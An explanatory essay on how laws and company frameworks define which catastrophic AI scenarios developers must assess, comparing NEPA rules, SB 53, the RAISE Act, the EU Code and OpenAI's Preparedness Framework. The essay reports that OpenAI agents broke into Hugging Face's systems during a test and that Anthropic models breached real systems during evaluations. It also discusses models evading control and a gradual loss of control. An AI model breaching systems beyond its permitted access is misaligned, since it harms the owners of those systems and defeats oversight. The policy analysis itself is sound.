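Many AI assessments have lists of scenarios but no model that analysts could run thousands of times. They can still compare the options under several different lists and see whether the same one comes out on top. Suppose the government adds an Option 3, which costs the same as the others and averts 55 of the 100 ordinary deaths and 40 per cent of E. Four teams produce lists that agree on ordinary accidents but give different values for E:

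| Extreme loss on the list (E) | Option 1 averts | Option 2 averts | Option 3 averts | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 71 | 3 |
| 200 | 60 | 130 | 135 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 60 | 4,030 | 3,255 | 2 |

Option 3 is best when E is between 12.5 and 250. Below that range, it averts at most five fewer deaths than Option 1, so it is sensible for a government that expects a small E but is unsure of the exact value. On the last list, it averts 775 fewer deaths than Option 2. The government then has to decide whether the evidence for that list is good enough to act on, and more scenarios with an E of 40 would not help it decide.

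A stable ranking is reassuring only if the lists differ in ways that matter. An organisation that wants a particular answer could choose lists that support it. The government also shouldn't choose an option by counting how many lists favour it, because the teams could change the result by producing several versions of the same list.

Assessors can also check the ranking by making different versions of the same list, splitting some scenarios and merging others, and asking a separate group to estimate the probabilities for each version. Every version covers the same risks, so if the best option changes, the choice depends partly on how the assessors divided those risks into scenarios.

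## Which scenarios laws and company policies require AI developers to consider

Assessors need to know what decision is being made before they can judge whether a scenario would change it. Legislators usually don't know this when they write a safety law, so they have to describe in general terms which scenarios companies must consider. The description can be so broad that companies have to study every disaster anyone can imagine, or so narrow that they are excused from studying one they could have prevented.

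### The worst-case rule of 1978

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US federal agencies have to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A 1978 rule from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, covered cases where an agency lacked important information about a possible harm. If the information was too expensive to get, or nobody knew how to get it, the agency could still approve the project, but it first had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

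Courts enforced the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo of oil in Galveston Bay, Texas. That scenario was definite, but the rule set no minimum probability and no test for when a case was bad enough to be the worst, so opponents of a project could always propose something worse.

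The Council replaced the rule in 1986, complaining that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies now had to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" impacts. These included low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed "within the rule of reason".

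The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had permitted a ski resort in Washington State without knowing how badly it would affect the local mule deer, and an appeals court had ruled that it must prepare a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act had never required one, and accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's view that the old rule distorted decisions by "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

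Critics of the 1986 rule feared that agencies would ignore a danger just because nobody had studied it. This is a serious worry for new technologies, because much of the evidence comes after the decision. The rule allowed theoretical methods that scientists generally accepted, so a calculation from known physics could qualify even without a past accident. An argument about how future AI systems will behave would be less likely to qualify, because researchers still disagree about the methods.

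The 1986 wording remained in substance for almost 40 years. In April 2025, following an executive order by President Trump, the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act and left agencies to rely on their own procedures. The Act still refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a phrase that Congress added in 2023, but it does not contain the Council's sentence about improbable catastrophes.

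### Reusing the structure for catastrophic uncertainty

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes using the structure of the 1986 rule in agencies' cost-benefit analyses of new regulations. White House guidance from 2003 let agencies present several scenarios when they couldn't estimate probabilities, but gave no instructions for building the scenarios or using the results. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023, but President Trump ordered its return in January 2025, so Farber's criticism of it is relevant again.

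Farber chose the environmental wording because agencies and judges already knew it. That advantage has shrunk since the Council withdrew its rules. He would add techniques for making decisions without probabilities, such as α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be.

Farber gives an example with two models of a decision, one predicting $1 billion of harm and the other $10 billion. If α, the weight on the highest prediction, is 0.7, the weighted average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10, or $7.3 billion. The calculation doesn't require anyone to judge which model is more likely to be right. But if someone adds a third model that predicts $1,000 billion, the average rises to about $700 billion, however weak the evidence for that model is.

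This makes α-maxmin very vulnerable to scenario inflation unless decision-makers have a separate rule for which worst cases to include. Farber asks them to choose a worst case that is "worth considering". They could use the 1986 standard of credible evidence to make that choice, which would exclude a number that someone had merely imagined.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one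 of three things:

- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires both the harm and one of three routes to it: the model helped someone build a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded control. The law therefore leaves out ordinary accidents. If a model helping to run an airport made a mistake that killed 200 people, none of the three routes would apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* incorrectly lists the harm and the three routes as if any one of them were enough.

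Under the single-incident requirement, whether harm meets the threshold also depends on how people divide events. Ten attacks that kill 40 people each would kill 400 in total, but none would pass the threshold unless a court treated them as one incident. The law does not define when linked events count as one. It also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that people could already find in much the same form without an AI model.

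California's law defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". A lawyer might reasonably call a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction immaterial because it is unlikely, or material because it implies thousands of expected deaths. The law doesn't set a standard of evidence, but it requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to disclose theirs by publishing a framework that describes how they set and assess their own danger thresholds. They must then follow that framework.

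Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether two companies considered the same scenarios. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

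New York's RAISE Act originally set a stricter test of likelihood. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Many foreseeable events are not probable, so that wording would have excluded most of the scenarios in the debate about AI catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

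### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

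A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories must always assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and must also search for others. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote a template framework for developers that also has four fixed categories and allows for others.

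For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. Estimates can be in words, such as "unlikely", or in numbers. The modelling should be "state of the art", a term the Code does not define, as Jackson and colleagues note. A company could therefore comply with three scenarios or 300, and a regulator would struggle to say which number was appropriate.

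The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How many scenarios are enough may depend more on the Commission's first disputes with companies than on the Code's text.

### OpenAI's five criteria

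Companies also have their own rules for deciding which dangers to watch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks an AI capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on an earlier framework by Meta:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
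- severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

Three capabilities currently qualify: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The fixed baseline in the fourth criterion is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any of them looking new. But another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing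 the change publicly.

The plausibility criterion is easy to meet because it requires developers to identify a path to harm but not to estimate its probability. The measurability criterion excludes many more scenarios. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower "research" category partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI moved models that carry out long plans, such as cyberattacks, without human direction to the same category because its account of how they would cause harm was not yet mature.

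Those are understandable reasons for not setting a test threshold, but they don't show that the risk is small. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. These events resemble the autonomous attacks that OpenAI had placed in the research category.

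OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training or test run that used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its more capable models. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, which gives a rough idea of the cost of addressing one more scenario.

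OpenAI also promised in that August statement to revise the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it was still applying the April 2025 version, according to its *Path to Astra*.

#### A risk that the law put back

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*) replied that the need for a social response does not excuse the company from studying the problem. OpenAI's earlier framework had described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests, which suggests the harm could be severe if such a model were possible. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks.

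European rules led OpenAI to address harmful manipulation again. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with SB 53 and the Code of Practice. The framework's approach to manipulation, which it calls exploratory, relies mainly on monitoring after release. The framework also adopts the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, and the financial threshold in one is at least 100 times that in the other.

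According to the second document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out from inconclusive tests. The same reasoning was a weak defence of extreme climate scenarios, but it is stronger here because further tests can show whether the model has the specific ability the threshold describes. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around a new model, Astra, on preliminary evidence that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. After further evaluations, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level.

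### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on three points.

| Rule | Minimum harm | Standard of plausibility | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 worst-case rule | None stated | None stated | An indication of how probable the worst case is |
| 1986 replacement | None stated | Reasonably foreseeable, including improbable catastrophes | Credible scientific evidence |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Foreseeable and material | Set by each developer |
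| EU Code of Practice | Significant, but no number | Actual or reasonably foreseeable | Scenarios, modelling and estimates by undefined "state of the art" methods |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | An identifiable causal path | Tests that closely follow the potential harm |

A minimum level of harm does not prevent scenario inflation, because it removes the mildest scenarios and keeps the most extreme. It may even encourage people to exaggerate a scenario so that it qualifies. Only requirements for plausibility and evidence can exclude an extreme scenario that has no support. The 1986 rule was stricter on both than the American state laws that now apply to AI.

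### A gradual loss of control

The rules differ most over harms that build up slowly. Suppose power companies, hospitals and banks spend 15 years handing more and more of their decisions to AI systems, which make fewer mistakes than people. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire. Eventually the systems make choices that the public dislikes, but nobody can switch them off or change them without causing long blackouts.

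If the 1978 rule applied to AI, an agency approving an early step would have to describe this outcome as a possible worst case. The 1986 rule would probably cover only part of it. The agency would have to consider a shortage of engineers, because credible evidence shows that people lose skills when machines take over their work, but an opponent could dismiss the permanent loss of control as conjecture.

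SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not cover most of this scenario, because people gave the control away, so the systems did not evade anyone, and the harm built up over years instead of arising from one incident. If a system later ignored an operator's order to restore power and 60 people died, that incident could qualify, but by then the dependence that made it dangerous would already exist.

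The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the scenario. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't require a sudden event or a minimum number of deaths. But each developer assesses only its own models. If ten companies' systems each ran a tenth of the grid, every company could truthfully report that people would manage without its system, even though they could not manage if they lost all ten at once.

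Under the Preparedness Framework, the scenario has a causal path, could be severe and new, and might be impossible to reverse. But it is not measurable under it, because OpenAI's tests measure what a model can do, not how much a country depends on it. The loss-of-control levels in the Frontier Governance Framework also leave out dependence. They rise as a model becomes more capable and better at evading oversight, so universal reliance on an obedient model would not raise its level.

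An electricity regulator could measure this dependence more easily than an AI developer. It could order power companies to run part of the grid for a day without AI and count how many sites managed it. The regulator wouldn't need to decide whether a permanent loss of control was plausible, because the drill would also prepare the companies for a cyberattack or a software failure.
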